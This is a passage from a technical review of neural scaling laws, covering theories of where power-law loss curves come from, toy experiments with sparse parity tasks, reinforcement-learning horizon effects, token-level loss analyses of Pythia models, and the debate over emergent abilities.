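L = L_0 + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where L_0 is the floor, m is the width of the network and ℓ is its number of layers. The width term is there because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and less so in a wider network. The depth term is there because successive layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. The number of parameters is about 12·m²·ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so the size terms together fall as N^(−1/3).

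According to the hypothesis, changing the data or the network design affects the coefficients but not the exponents. Text with twice the c_D would take eight times as much data to reach the same reducible loss, but each further halving of that loss would still take eight times as much data as the last.

Hoffmann and colleagues' runs are compatible with a fixed data exponent of 1/3 but don't confirm it. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* fits the exponents freely to the roughly 200 runs with the lowest losses and gets 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data. The data exponent has a stated error of 0.01, which puts it about three standard errors below 1/3. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the same runs gives 0.37, slightly above 1/3. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits each model size in these runs separately and finds data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, a wide range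 if the exponent is supposed to be fixed.

Liu and colleagues also cite two exponents from Hestness and colleagues, 0.30 and 0.36, as early signs of the one-third law. But those values come from translation models of fixed size. When model size could grow with the data, the exponent was only 0.128.

### Exponents for different resources

Some results that seem relevant to this dispute concern the number of parameters, not the amount of data. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained random-feature models on data with a power-law spectrum similar to that of language. The parameter exponent was about 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with an optimizer that also corrects for curvature. The training process can therefore change an exponent even when the data contain a power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) supports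 the view that the power law comes from the data. It attributes the effect of model size to the long tail of rare tokens and the limited size of the embedding, and its predictions closely match results on two text collections.

| Work | Resource varied | Exponent | Proposed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Data, with ample compute | 0.14 to 0.19 | Statistics of the text |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | Data, in one pass over a random graph | 0.75 | Unknown |
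| Liu and colleagues | Training time | 1/3 | Softmax |
| Lee and colleagues | Data, in one pass with tuned step size | 1/3 | Softmax |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | Data in one pass, or parameters | 1/3 for each | Softmax for data, network structure for parameters |
| Ramani and Jain | Parameters | 0.12 or 0.31 | Optimizer and spectrum |

An exponent for training time also applies to data only if the model sees each token once and the step size and batch size stay about the same. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the real limit is the number of training steps, so a developer with enough varied, good-quality text could keep lowering the loss by training longer on it. The earlier experiments on repetition support this only for the first few epochs.

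The exponents for data may conflict less than they appear to. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their learning curves as straight lines on log-log axes without subtracting a floor, which makes an exponent look smaller. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for example, the total loss has a slope of only 0.19 at 22 million tokens. So a small dataset could give a slope of 0.14 to 0.19 even if the reducible loss falls with an exponent near 0.3. The estimates of γ also leave out a floor, so including one would change both the prediction and the measurement.

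*Neural Scaling Universality* suggests another reconciliation, in which the data determine the exponent early in training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the softmax determines it later. This would require the data's influence to fade, because if the loss contained one term falling as D^(−0.19) and another as D^(−1/3), the slower one would eventually dominate and the curve would get shallower with scale. Similarly, in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, if the softmax made δ equal to 1/3, the data exponent would still be γ/(2β), which is smaller.

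### An experiment that would separate the two positions

Researchers could vary the statistics of the text and keep everything else the same by using artificial languages with layers of rules, whose designers can set γ and β independently. For example, one language could have γ/(2β) = 0.15 and another 0.6, with equally peaked next-token probabilities in both. Researchers would train the same network on each language in a single pass, using the best step size for each amount of data, and include a floor in the fit.

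If the data determine the exponent, halving the reducible loss should take about 100 times as much data in the first language and about 3 times as much in the second. If universality holds, it should take 8 times as much in both. If both limits apply, the first language would need 100 times as much data and the second 8 times as much. The experiment could also keep the number of steps fixed and vary how many of the tokens are new, to tell whether data or steps matter.

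Existing comparisons do not rule out other explanations. Over their first eight points, the measured slopes for TinyStories and WikiText differ by more than their error ranges. This suggests that the slope depends on the data, but a difference in the floors could have the same effect. The series from word pairs to real text changed both the structure of the probabilities and how peaked they were, with estimated entropy falling from 5.40 nats for word pairs to 3.18 for real text.

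### Why natural data might contain a power law

If the data do supply the power law, there should be a reason why text, images and other natural data have one. One informal argument starts from hierarchy. Biology divides into branches, branches into topics and topics into particular facts. Suppose each item splits into b narrower ones, and each level as a whole carries r times as much useful information as the level above it. An item at level j then has an importance proportional to (r/b)^j and a rank of roughly b^j, so importance falls with rank k as k^(−(α+1)), where

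α = ln(1/r)/ln b

With b = 10 and r = 0.5, α is 0.30, and the formula for rare sub-problems gives a data exponent of 0.23. With r = 0.9, the data exponent is only 0.04. If r is far below 1, a few broad facts contain almost all the useful information, so learning ends quickly. If r is above 1, most of the information is in details too fine for any learner to learn, and the data look like noise.

The question is then why r would stay roughly constant and slightly below 1. Mixing different kinds of data may help keep it constant. A web scrape combines chemistry textbooks, fan fiction and computer code, each with structure at its own scales, and together they may cover the range of scales more evenly than any one of them does. The world is also so much larger than any model that finer detail doesn't run out in practice.

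A power law in frequencies isn't enough, though, because the information that improves predictions has to be spread over many scales. For example, a dataset might consist of flips from a few coins that land heads one time in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on. The frequencies cover a huge range, but a learner needs only one number per coin, and after that more data hardly helps.

Brill's point about which tasks people choose may also apply here, because general-purpose learners are useful only on data with r in the right range. That would explain why power laws are common in machine learning, but not where the structure comes from. The whole argument is untested because nobody has measured r for real text.

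### A matching loss curve without useful skills

Even a correct explanation of the exponent may reveal little about what a model can do. In Maloney and colleagues' model, which doesn't learn its own features, the power law comes only from the spectrum of the data. A model trained on meaningless data with the same spectrum as real text could therefore show the same power-law fall in loss, even though it would be useful only for predicting that data.

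In the random-graph experiments, the loss curves fit a power law about as well as those for language, and sometimes better, but a fully trained model has learned only which nodes link to which. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

On real text, a lower loss still matters, because some tokens are hard to predict without knowing a fact or doing a calculation. But a model's abilities depend on what the text contains, and developers can change the text without changing the exponent. In the sub-problem theory, making mathematical text ten times as common cuts the total data needed to learn a given piece of mathematics to a tenth. Choosing examples more carefully may also change the slope of the loss curve. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues in which selecting the training data made the loss fall faster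 than a power law.

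## Experiments on tasks with known sub-problems

Nobody can list the sub-problems in natural text or count how often each one comes up. Some researchers therefore build tasks from sub-problems whose frequencies they choose, and check whether networks learn them in the predicted order and at the predicted rate. Most of these tasks use sparse parities, in which the network has to find the few bits that determine the answer.

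### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues combined 500 sparse parities into one task. Each input starts with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The answer is the parity of three particular task bits, and the control bit that is on determines which three. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common one makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

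The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for up to 200,000 steps. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the common subtasks generally dropped first, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. To study the effect of data, Michaud and colleagues also trained a large network repeatedly on fixed datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The smallest contained, on average, less than one example of the rarest subtask, and the largest contained about 290.

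All the average loss curves looked like power laws, but their exponents differed somewhat from the theory.

| Resource | Predicted exponent | Prediction for α = 0.4 | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.40 | A bit too low for small α, too high for large α |
| Data, many passes | α/(α+1) | 0.29 | Well above the prediction for small α |
| Training steps, one pass | α/(α+1) | 0.29 | 0.45 for α = 0.4 |

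The gap for training steps is large in practice. Halving the loss takes about 11 times as many steps with an exponent of 0.29, but fewer than 5 times as many with 0.45.

Part of the gap is because learning times grew as 1/p^0.81 instead of 1/p, where p is the subtask's frequency. The hundredth most common subtask is about 630 times rarer than the first, but by this fit it takes only about 185 times as long to learn. This slower growth raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.35.

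The rest of the gap may arise because the experiment has only 500 subtasks, while the theory adds up the frequencies of infinitely many unlearned sub-problems. With a finite list, that sum falls to zero as the last subtasks are learned, so the loss curve gets steeper. By the time a network has learned the first hundred subtasks, the unlearned share of the data is about a tenth of what it was after the first subtask, compared with about a fifth for an infinite list. Combining this with the faster learning times gives an average exponent of about 0.44. The close match with 0.45 may be partly luck, because the result depends on which part of the curve one fits.

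Michaud and colleagues suspect that their stopping rule caused the discrepancy in the data exponent. They recorded the loss at the point in training where the average loss was lowest, but some networks went on to learn more subtasks after that. The number of subtasks a network eventually learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts.

These experiments show that networks trained by gradient descent can learn separate skills roughly in order of frequency, and that the combined result can be a power law. But Michaud and colleagues built the power law into the data, and their choice of parity made sudden gains likely, because a partly correct set of bits is no better than a guess. The control bits also label each example with its subtask. Text has no such labels, so a language model has to work out which skill applies as well as learn the skill.

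### A solvable model of the learning curves

Nam and colleagues explain the plateaus and drops with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has the correct function for each skill built in and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so when both start out tiny, both grow slowly. As they get larger, they speed each other up. The strength of skill k after training time T, as a share of its final value, is

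1 / (1 + K·e^(−c·p_k·T))

where K is large if the starting strength is small, and c depends on the step size and on how large the correct outputs are. Frequency and time appear only as the product p_k·T, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same S-shaped curve ten times more slowly.

From this, Nam and colleagues prove the same exponents for parameters, data and training time that Michaud and colleagues derived informally, and they also derive one for compute. If a model has room for N skills, it is best to train just long enough to learn the N-th, which takes a time T proportional to N^(α+1). Compute C, defined here as N·T, then grows as N^(α+2), and the loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). With α = 0.4, halving the loss takes 64 times the compute.

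Real networks have to discover these functions, so Nam and colleagues added one constant for each resource. They fitted the constants to a network learning a single skill with 32 task bits, three of them relevant. This network learned about 22 times more slowly than the ideal model, and it needed four hidden neurons and about 800 examples of the skill.

They then used these constants to predict how networks would learn five skills with α = 0.6. If each skill takes 800 examples of its own to learn, a network should need a dataset of about 1,350 examples to learn the most common skill and about 17,700 to learn the least common. The predictions matched the points at which the skills appeared as training time, data or network width increased.

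The model matched the networks less closely in the details. Networks took longer to finish learning a skill than the model predicted, because several neurons contributed to the same skill and some of them grew slowly. When a dataset contained only a few examples of a skill, the model predicted slight progress, but the networks made almost none. The results for width varied a lot between runs because some small networks used their neurons on rare skills and missed common ones.

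In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain why a model with separate, built-in skills can describe a network whose skills are neither separate nor built in. If the skills' frequencies are far enough apart, the network finishes learning one skill before it has made noticeable progress on the next, so the skills hardly interfere. This explanation is less convincing for rarer skills, because their frequencies are closer together. With α = 0.6, the most common skill is three times as common as the second, but the hundredth is only 1.6% more common than the next. A test with five skills can't show whether the model still works when frequencies are that close. Nam and colleagues' long power-law curves come from simulating the solvable model, not from training networks on hundreds of skills.

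### The optimizer and the Domino effect

In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, networks learned rare skills faster than the solvable model predicts. The optimizer may explain the difference. Nam and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent, while Michaud and colleagues used Adam.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, used Adam to train a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. Rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one, so they call this the Domino effect.

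The cause is easiest to see in SignGD, a simpler relative of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. At first, the common skill has a much larger gradient, so it determines the direction for almost every parameter. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient nearly vanishes and the rare skill's gradient sets the direction. The steps stay the same size, however small that gradient is. In simulations with two skills, the rarer one took at most about twice as long to learn under SignGD, while under plain gradient descent its learning time grew as 1/p. Adam was in between.

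The Domino model assumes the extreme case, in which each skill is far more common than the next and the network learns them one at a time, each in the same number of steps. After S steps, the network has learned n ∝ S skills, and the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), as in the earlier derivations. The exponent for steps is therefore α instead of α/(α+1). With α = 0.4, halving the loss takes about 6 times as many steps, rather than 11 times.

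The Domino model also makes the exponents for parameters and steps equal. *Physics of Skill Learning* notes that this equality fits the revised language-model exponents of Besiroglu's group better than the quantization model does. But the Domino model's main assumption fails when skill frequencies follow a power law, because neighboring skills far down the list have nearly equal frequencies. When Liu's group repeated the multitask parity experiment with several Adam settings, the exponents varied with them. With the best settings, the exponents for parameters and steps mostly lay between α/(α+1) and α. The frequencies of sub-problems alone therefore don't determine the exponent, even in a task made to fit the theory.

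In another simulation, 1,000 skills had to share a smaller number of parameters, so progress on one could help or harm another. The kth most common skill had a frequency proportional to 1/k, as in Zipf's law. The sub-problem formula gives an exponent of zero for this distribution, but the loss fell with a parameter exponent of about 0.34, the value that Hoffmann's group fitted to language models. This match may come from the finite number of skills. A learner that had mastered only the n most common skills would miss a share of the data proportional to ln(1,000/n). Between n = 10 and n = 250, that share falls with an average exponent of about 0.37, even if the skills don't interfere.

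### When one sub-problem depends on another

Michaud and colleagues' subtasks are independent, but real skills often build on simpler ones. Liu's group tested how this affects learning with three equally common parities. Two covered separate pairs of bits, and the third covered all four of those bits, so a network could get the third answer by combining the first two. The network began to learn the third parity just after it mastered the others. When the third parity instead covered four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later.

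In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a much stronger effect with larger parities. In their compositional version of multitask sparse parity, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits in the corresponding subtasks. They used 64 task bits and four simple subtasks of four bits each. The composite subtask was the parity of all those 16 bits.

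They trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple subtasks and the composite one, and another 40 on the composite one alone. In the mixed group, 27 networks learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million, a fifth of which were composite. No network in the other group learned it after 2 billion composite examples. The typical network that succeeded with the mix therefore needed at least 50 times fewer composite examples.

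The likely reason is the size of the search. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the simple parities only needs to combine four answers. This explanation also fits the finding that networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, since they could compute the simple parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. Of the 40 networks with a single hidden layer, 19 learned the composite subtask.

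The order of learning here depends on more than frequency, since all five subtasks were equally common. As with the stepping stones described earlier, adding examples of simpler skills may help a model learn a complex skill more than adding examples of that skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* warns that the task is contrived and that narrow training works well in many real domains. The paper also doesn't measure how dependence between skills changes the exponent of the loss curve.

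In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) consider both how sub-problems depend on each other and how often they occur. They estimate that the time to learn a sub-problem is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. In their hierarchical parity task, the answer at each node of a tree combines a local parity with the parent node's answer.

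In one experiment, each of 32 tasks applied NAND to two parities, a private one and one shared with other tasks. NAND gives 0 only when both parities are 1, so a private parity of 0 determines the answer, while a private parity of 1 leaves both answers equally likely. Learning only the private parity therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. The loss on one task levelled off near half a bit after the network learned the private parity, then dropped once it learned the shared one. This shows that performance on a task with several parts can improve in steps instead of all at once.

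The mix of data can also change the order in which networks learn the same functions. Networks learned the parents first when questions about a child were 1.1 times as common as questions about its parent. When questions about the child were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by finding each answer directly instead of building on the parent's.

Skills that depend on one another can still have power-law frequencies, as in the earlier argument from hierarchy, when they form a tree whose deeper skills are more numerous but rarer. Minniti and colleagues imposed three values of α on such a tree. The measured exponents for parameters were within 6% of the prediction, while those for data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted. They also derive the earlier formula for skills that become harder with rank, α/(α+1+δ), but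 they tested only δ = 0, so the predicted effect of difficulty remains untested in this task.

### Horizon length

Reinforcement learning allows a different test of difficulty. The learner takes actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. Learning is harder when it is unclear which action earned a reward.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) isolated this difficulty using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At each step, the network labels a random digit and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right, but the training method also gives each action credit for later rewards. The horizon length h sets how far ahead this credit extends, and Hilton and colleagues varied it from 1 to 256.

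Since the digits are independent, later rewards say nothing about whether an earlier label was right, and counting them only adds noise to the gradient. For a simple training method, the variance of the gradient is approximately

V_task + V_credit·(h + 1/h − 2)

When h = 1, the only noise is that of the task itself. For large h, the variance grows in proportion to h, so keeping the same precision takes proportionally more samples. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be a constant plus a term proportional to h.

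The measured number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this rule closely, though less closely for short horizons and larger models. At very short horizons, the number fell slightly as h increased, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to poorly tuned settings.

The constant matters for extrapolation. Suppose a task with horizon h needs (100 + h) million samples. Raising h from 1 to 10 then increases the total by only 9%, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 increases it about ninefold. Someone who assumed that data needs are always proportional to the horizon would overestimate the first increase. In either case, a longer horizon mainly raises the amount of experience needed at every model size, without changing the exponent that relates size to compute.

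To measure that exponent in games, Hilton and colleagues needed a smooth measure of performance. In the shooting game StarPilot, going from 5 to 10 points may take much more skill than going from 15 to 20. They therefore measured a player's performance as the least compute any model in the same family would need to reach the player's score. They found that this measure depends on model size and experience through a formula like the one Kaplan's group used for language. The formula implies the best model size for each compute budget C.

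| Environment | Best model size grows as | Implied s |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen, simple randomly generated video games | C^0.40 to C^0.65 | 1.5 to 0.5 |
| MNIST, with different horizons | C^0.66 to C^0.80 | 0.5 to 0.25 |
| Dota 2, a strategy game, one against one | C^0.76 | 0.3 |

With s = 0.3, a model ten times larger should get only about twice as much experience. But Hilton and colleagues used each training run to cover many compute budgets, and some of their larger models were undertrained. They think careful measurements might show optimal model size growing as C^0.5 everywhere, as Hoffmann's group found for language.

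The amount of experience needed varied between tasks much more clearly than the exponents did. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much experience on Dota 2 as on MNIST with h = 1, although the two had similar exponents. Differences in horizon could explain this, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

This measure of performance is itself a quantity of compute, so it can't show how much experience a better score takes. CoinRun, a Procgen game that the player either wins or loses, allows a more direct comparison. The ratio of losses to wins fell with compute C as C^(−0.40) in easy mode and C^(−0.48) in hard mode, so the curve was no shallower in the harder version. Halving the ratio took about 6 times the compute in easy mode and 4 times in hard mode.

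### Reinforcement learning at larger scale

More recent work supports the idea that reinforcement learning can scale predictably. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to small runs in StarPilot and in Craftax, another randomly generated game. The curves accurately predicted performance, the best use of compute and the best training settings for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. To get a smooth measure of performance, the researchers used a version of the Elo ratings from chess instead of the average score.

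For language models, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a power law between mathematical reasoning performance and the resources used for reinforcement learning. Curves fitted to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. These models had already learned much from text, so the result doesn't show how much experience a model would need to learn the same skills from scratch.

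In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a language-model agent may take many turns, using tools and reading the results, before it receives a single reward for success or failure. The paper cites Hilton and colleagues' result to support adjusting the number of turns to the agent's ability instead of always allowing the maximum. But the MNIST network gets a reward at every step and never has to explore. An agent that almost never succeeds learns nothing from most of its attempts, so the amount of experience it needs could grow much faster than the horizon.

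Long horizons may even prevent more data from helping. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested methods that learn from a fixed record of past behavior, using datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Even with this much data, many of the methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance, and the paper identifies the long horizon as the main cause.

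## Evidence of sub-problems inside trained models

Networks learn constructed parity tasks in separate pieces, but researchers designed those tasks to have such pieces. To see whether language models also learn text in pieces, researchers have tracked the loss on individual tokens, grouped tokens that a model seems to predict by the same means, and looked for mechanisms that form suddenly.

### Loss curves for single tokens

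Michaud and colleagues compared seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. They measured each model's loss on the same roughly 10 million tokens of held-out text. The average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models. They left the largest model out of the fit because it was off the trend.

If each token depended on a single sub-problem, the loss on that token would stay high until a model was large enough to learn the sub-problem, then drop. Some tokens behaved this way, but on most, the loss fell at several model sizes. Unlike in the parity task, the losses also didn't split into learned and unlearned groups. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right answer a probability of 3% or less.

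Michaud and colleagues explain tokens whose loss falls gradually with an analogy from genetics, where some traits depend on one gene and others on many. A token whose loss drops once would be "monogenic", meaning that it depends on one sub-problem, while the gradual ones would be "polygenic" and depend on several. To predict the next word of a physics lecture, for example, a model may need grammar, the topic and a particular fact, and models may learn these at different sizes.

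This makes the theory harder to refute. With seven models, there are only six gaps between sizes, so any falling curve can be read as up to six sudden drops. Each model is about 2.6 times larger than the last on average, so a drop that looks sudden could be gradual between those sizes. Michaud and colleagues add that some sharp drops may be noise, since they didn't have several training runs at each size to average.

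A riskier prediction of the theory is that loss should fall together on tokens that depend on the same sub-problem. Testing this requires identifying sub-problems without looking at the loss curves.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to do this by grouping tokens according to their gradients:

1. They ran the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters including the embedding, on test text. They kept 10,000 tokens to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, leaving out many that it could have predicted by copying a sequence from earlier in the text.
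2. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, a list of about 19 million numbers.
3. They scaled the gradients to the same length and measured the angle between every pair. A small angle suggests that the model uses the same parameters in the same way for both predictions.
4. They converted the angles to similarities and used a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, to divide the tokens into a preset number of groups, such as 400.

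Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, so the right answers were different numbers but followed the same rule. In another, it predicted line breaks in text of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of line length. Most groups contained only one predicted token, but their examples usually also shared a reason for predicting it. A model trained on TinyStories gave simpler groups, such as predicting "time" after "Once upon a" and a comma after an opening phrase like "One day".

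Other groups had no clear meaning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) calls it a practical weakness of the theory that the groups often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

The method also can't show that skills are separate, because the algorithm puts every token in exactly one group even if the model's skills overlap. It assumes that each token depends on one sub-problem, although the loss curves suggest that most tokens depend on several. Choosing tokens with very low loss should make the assumption more accurate, but it also limits the sample to tokens that a very small model has learned to predict.

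### Do the group sizes follow a power law?

In theory, the size of the k-th largest group should be proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is the exponent for parameters. Since the measured exponent is 0.083, the slope on a log-log plot of size against rank should be about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 between the 100th and 1,000th groups, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. They didn't know the right number of groups, so they tried many different numbers and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. Some of those curves didn't look like clean power laws.

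An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope is very large when converted to data needs:

| Slope | α | Data exponent a_D | Data multiple to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 67 million |
| −1.08 (predicted) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 12,000 |
| −1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 36 |
| −1.44 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 10 |

The prediction is also uncertain because the exponent of 0.083 describes the total loss, while the theory concerns only the part above the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues allowed for a floor and found an exponent for parameters of about 0.35, which would predict a slope of −1.35. The measured slope is closer to this second prediction but is compatible with both exponents, even though they differ by a factor of four.

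Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they had chosen the frequencies. The method gave a slope of about −1.1, but the true slope was −1.4. This error would lower the predicted data exponent from 0.29 to 0.09. The group sizes are therefore only weak evidence that sub-problems in text follow a power law, and they provide almost no information about its exponent.

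### Induction heads

The induction head is the clearest example of a single mechanism forming abruptly. Attention heads are parts of a Transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. An induction head is one that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Anya Kovalenko" once, an induction head can predict "Kovalenko" the next time "Anya" appears, even if the name was not in the training data.

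The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first records, at each position, which token came just before. The second finds a position where the recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. As with the bits in sparse parity, neither head is much use for this purpose without the other, which may be why the mechanism forms suddenly.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in language models of different sizes. The heads formed abruptly during training, and the models became much better at using earlier context at the same time. The change was large enough to show in the average loss.

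Induction heads show that gradient descent can produce a distinct, reusable mechanism in a short stretch of training on real text. But researchers noticed them partly because they help predict so many tokens, and most sub-problems in the theory would be far too rare to have a visible effect. The gradient method was also poor at grouping the tokens that models predict by induction, even though induction is the mechanism with the best independent evidence. This is one reason Michaud and colleagues left those tokens out.

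### Sudden changes beneath smooth curves

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra look for smaller transitions and address the problem of tokens that depend on several skills. They split each stretch of the path the model's parameters take during training into movements along fixed directions, choosing those in which the loss surface curves most sharply. They calculate how much each movement changed the loss on each token, then group tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

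The first test of this method used a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Adding a column sometimes requires carrying a 1 from the column before. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced no group in which more than 51% of the tokens involved carrying. Grouping them using the separate directions produced one group in which 97% did. About a third of the new groups improved suddenly after the ordinary loss had flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

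They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one group of predictions with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The ordinary loss on these groups fell smoothly, but the loss along a single direction changed suddenly.

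This is some of the best evidence that gradual improvement on real text can contain faster changes. It doesn't establish that the model learned separate skills, because the choice of directions can itself create sudden changes, just as a walker rounding a bend at a steady speed goes north quickly for a while and then hardly at all. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded more than half of the tokens for a typical direction, because the loss on those tokens rose along it, and they consider the best choice of directions an open question.

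Minniti and colleagues tried to recover sub-problems from a Transformer that turns numerals into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They looked for groups of predictions that improved together during each stage of training, and found 13 candidate sub-problems. The model learned three of these almost immediately and most of the others between about 250 and 1,500 steps. In a finer breakdown, the sub-problems learned later tended to help with fewer predictions and involve more parts of the network. This fits their theory that models learn common and easy sub-problems first.

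A second model built from the 13 units predicted the same next token as the original 85% of the time, with 36% of the parameters. But Minniti and colleagues assumed in their search that each prediction either needs a unit or doesn't, and the task follows a short, known procedure. They haven't tested the method on ordinary text or large models.

A network can also succeed suddenly after learning gradually, as in sparse parity. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks slowly learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A sub-problem may therefore affect the loss all at once even if the network learns it gradually.

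### Can the choice of metric create sudden abilities?

Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, researchers can't predict an emergent ability from the results of smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

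Suppose the answer to a problem has ten digits, and a model's loss per digit halves each time the model grows tenfold. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Relative model size | Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 18% |
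| 1,000 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 65% |

The chance of getting one digit right rises steadily from the start. But if the test gives no credit for partly right answers, the smallest model looks incapable, and the ability seems to appear somewhere between the second and fourth models. A small test strengthens this impression, because with only 100 questions the smallest model would probably score exactly zero.

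Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that Schaeffer's group found this kind of gradual progress on addition when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that abilities appear to emerge suddenly only because of the choice of metric.

Others think this goes too far. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) denies that the claimed abilities "evaporate" under other metrics, and objects that Schaeffer's group used a very strict threshold when counting emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that the group accepted that some jumps could be genuine, and reports discontinuous changes in small models using continuous measures. All-or-nothing scores also matter most for many purposes, such as arithmetic, where an answer with one wrong digit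 is still wrong.

Michaud and colleagues explain sudden abilities differently. They suggest that an ability appears suddenly when the task depends on one sub-problem, or on several that a model learns at about the same scale. Some of their loss curves for single tokens drop sharply, and the objection about metrics does not apply to these curves because loss changes continuously with the probability of the right token. But the researchers accept that gradual improvement seems typical, and that a smooth process might explain it more simply than many hidden steps.

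Both explanations could be correct, because a smooth average can hide sudden gains. The second model in the table gets 71% of digits right. If it has a 71% chance of getting each digit right, it gets 3% of whole answers right. If it has instead mastered 41% of the problems and gets half the digits right on the rest, it gets about 41% of whole answers right. The average score per digit is the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by checking whether the correct digits are scattered across problems or concentrated in a few kinds.

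### Game positions in AlphaZero

How often sub-problems occur is easier to measure in board games, because researchers can count how often each position comes up. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) uses positions as stand-ins for sub-problems in its study of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself and uses a neural network to judge positions.

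In Connect Four and Pentago, the k-th most common position appeared with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Random play gave a similar curve, so the pattern comes mainly from the rules of the games. If each position leads to b equally likely new ones, there are b^j positions after j moves, each with a frequency of b^(−j). Frequency therefore falls roughly as one over rank, in flat steps that real play smooths out.

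These frequencies fall too slowly for the sub-problem formula, which needs α above zero, so the positions can't simply be the theory's sub-problems. Neumann and Gros also note that the positions are probably not independent, since what a model learns from one often applies to similar ones.

The networks learned common positions better than rare ones, as the theory predicts. The common positions come early in the game, and a conventional solver took far longer to work them out, so the networks didn't learn them better because they were easier. However, what is hard for a solver may not be hard for a network. The loss rose smoothly with rank instead of jumping at the boundary between learned and unlearned positions.

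Neumann and Gros also changed how randomly the trained programs chose their moves, which changed how often different positions came up. The exponent relating playing strength to network size changed too, but not in the proportion the theory predicts. The quality of the move choices hadn't deteriorated at the settings they compared, which supports the view that the frequencies of positions affect the exponent.

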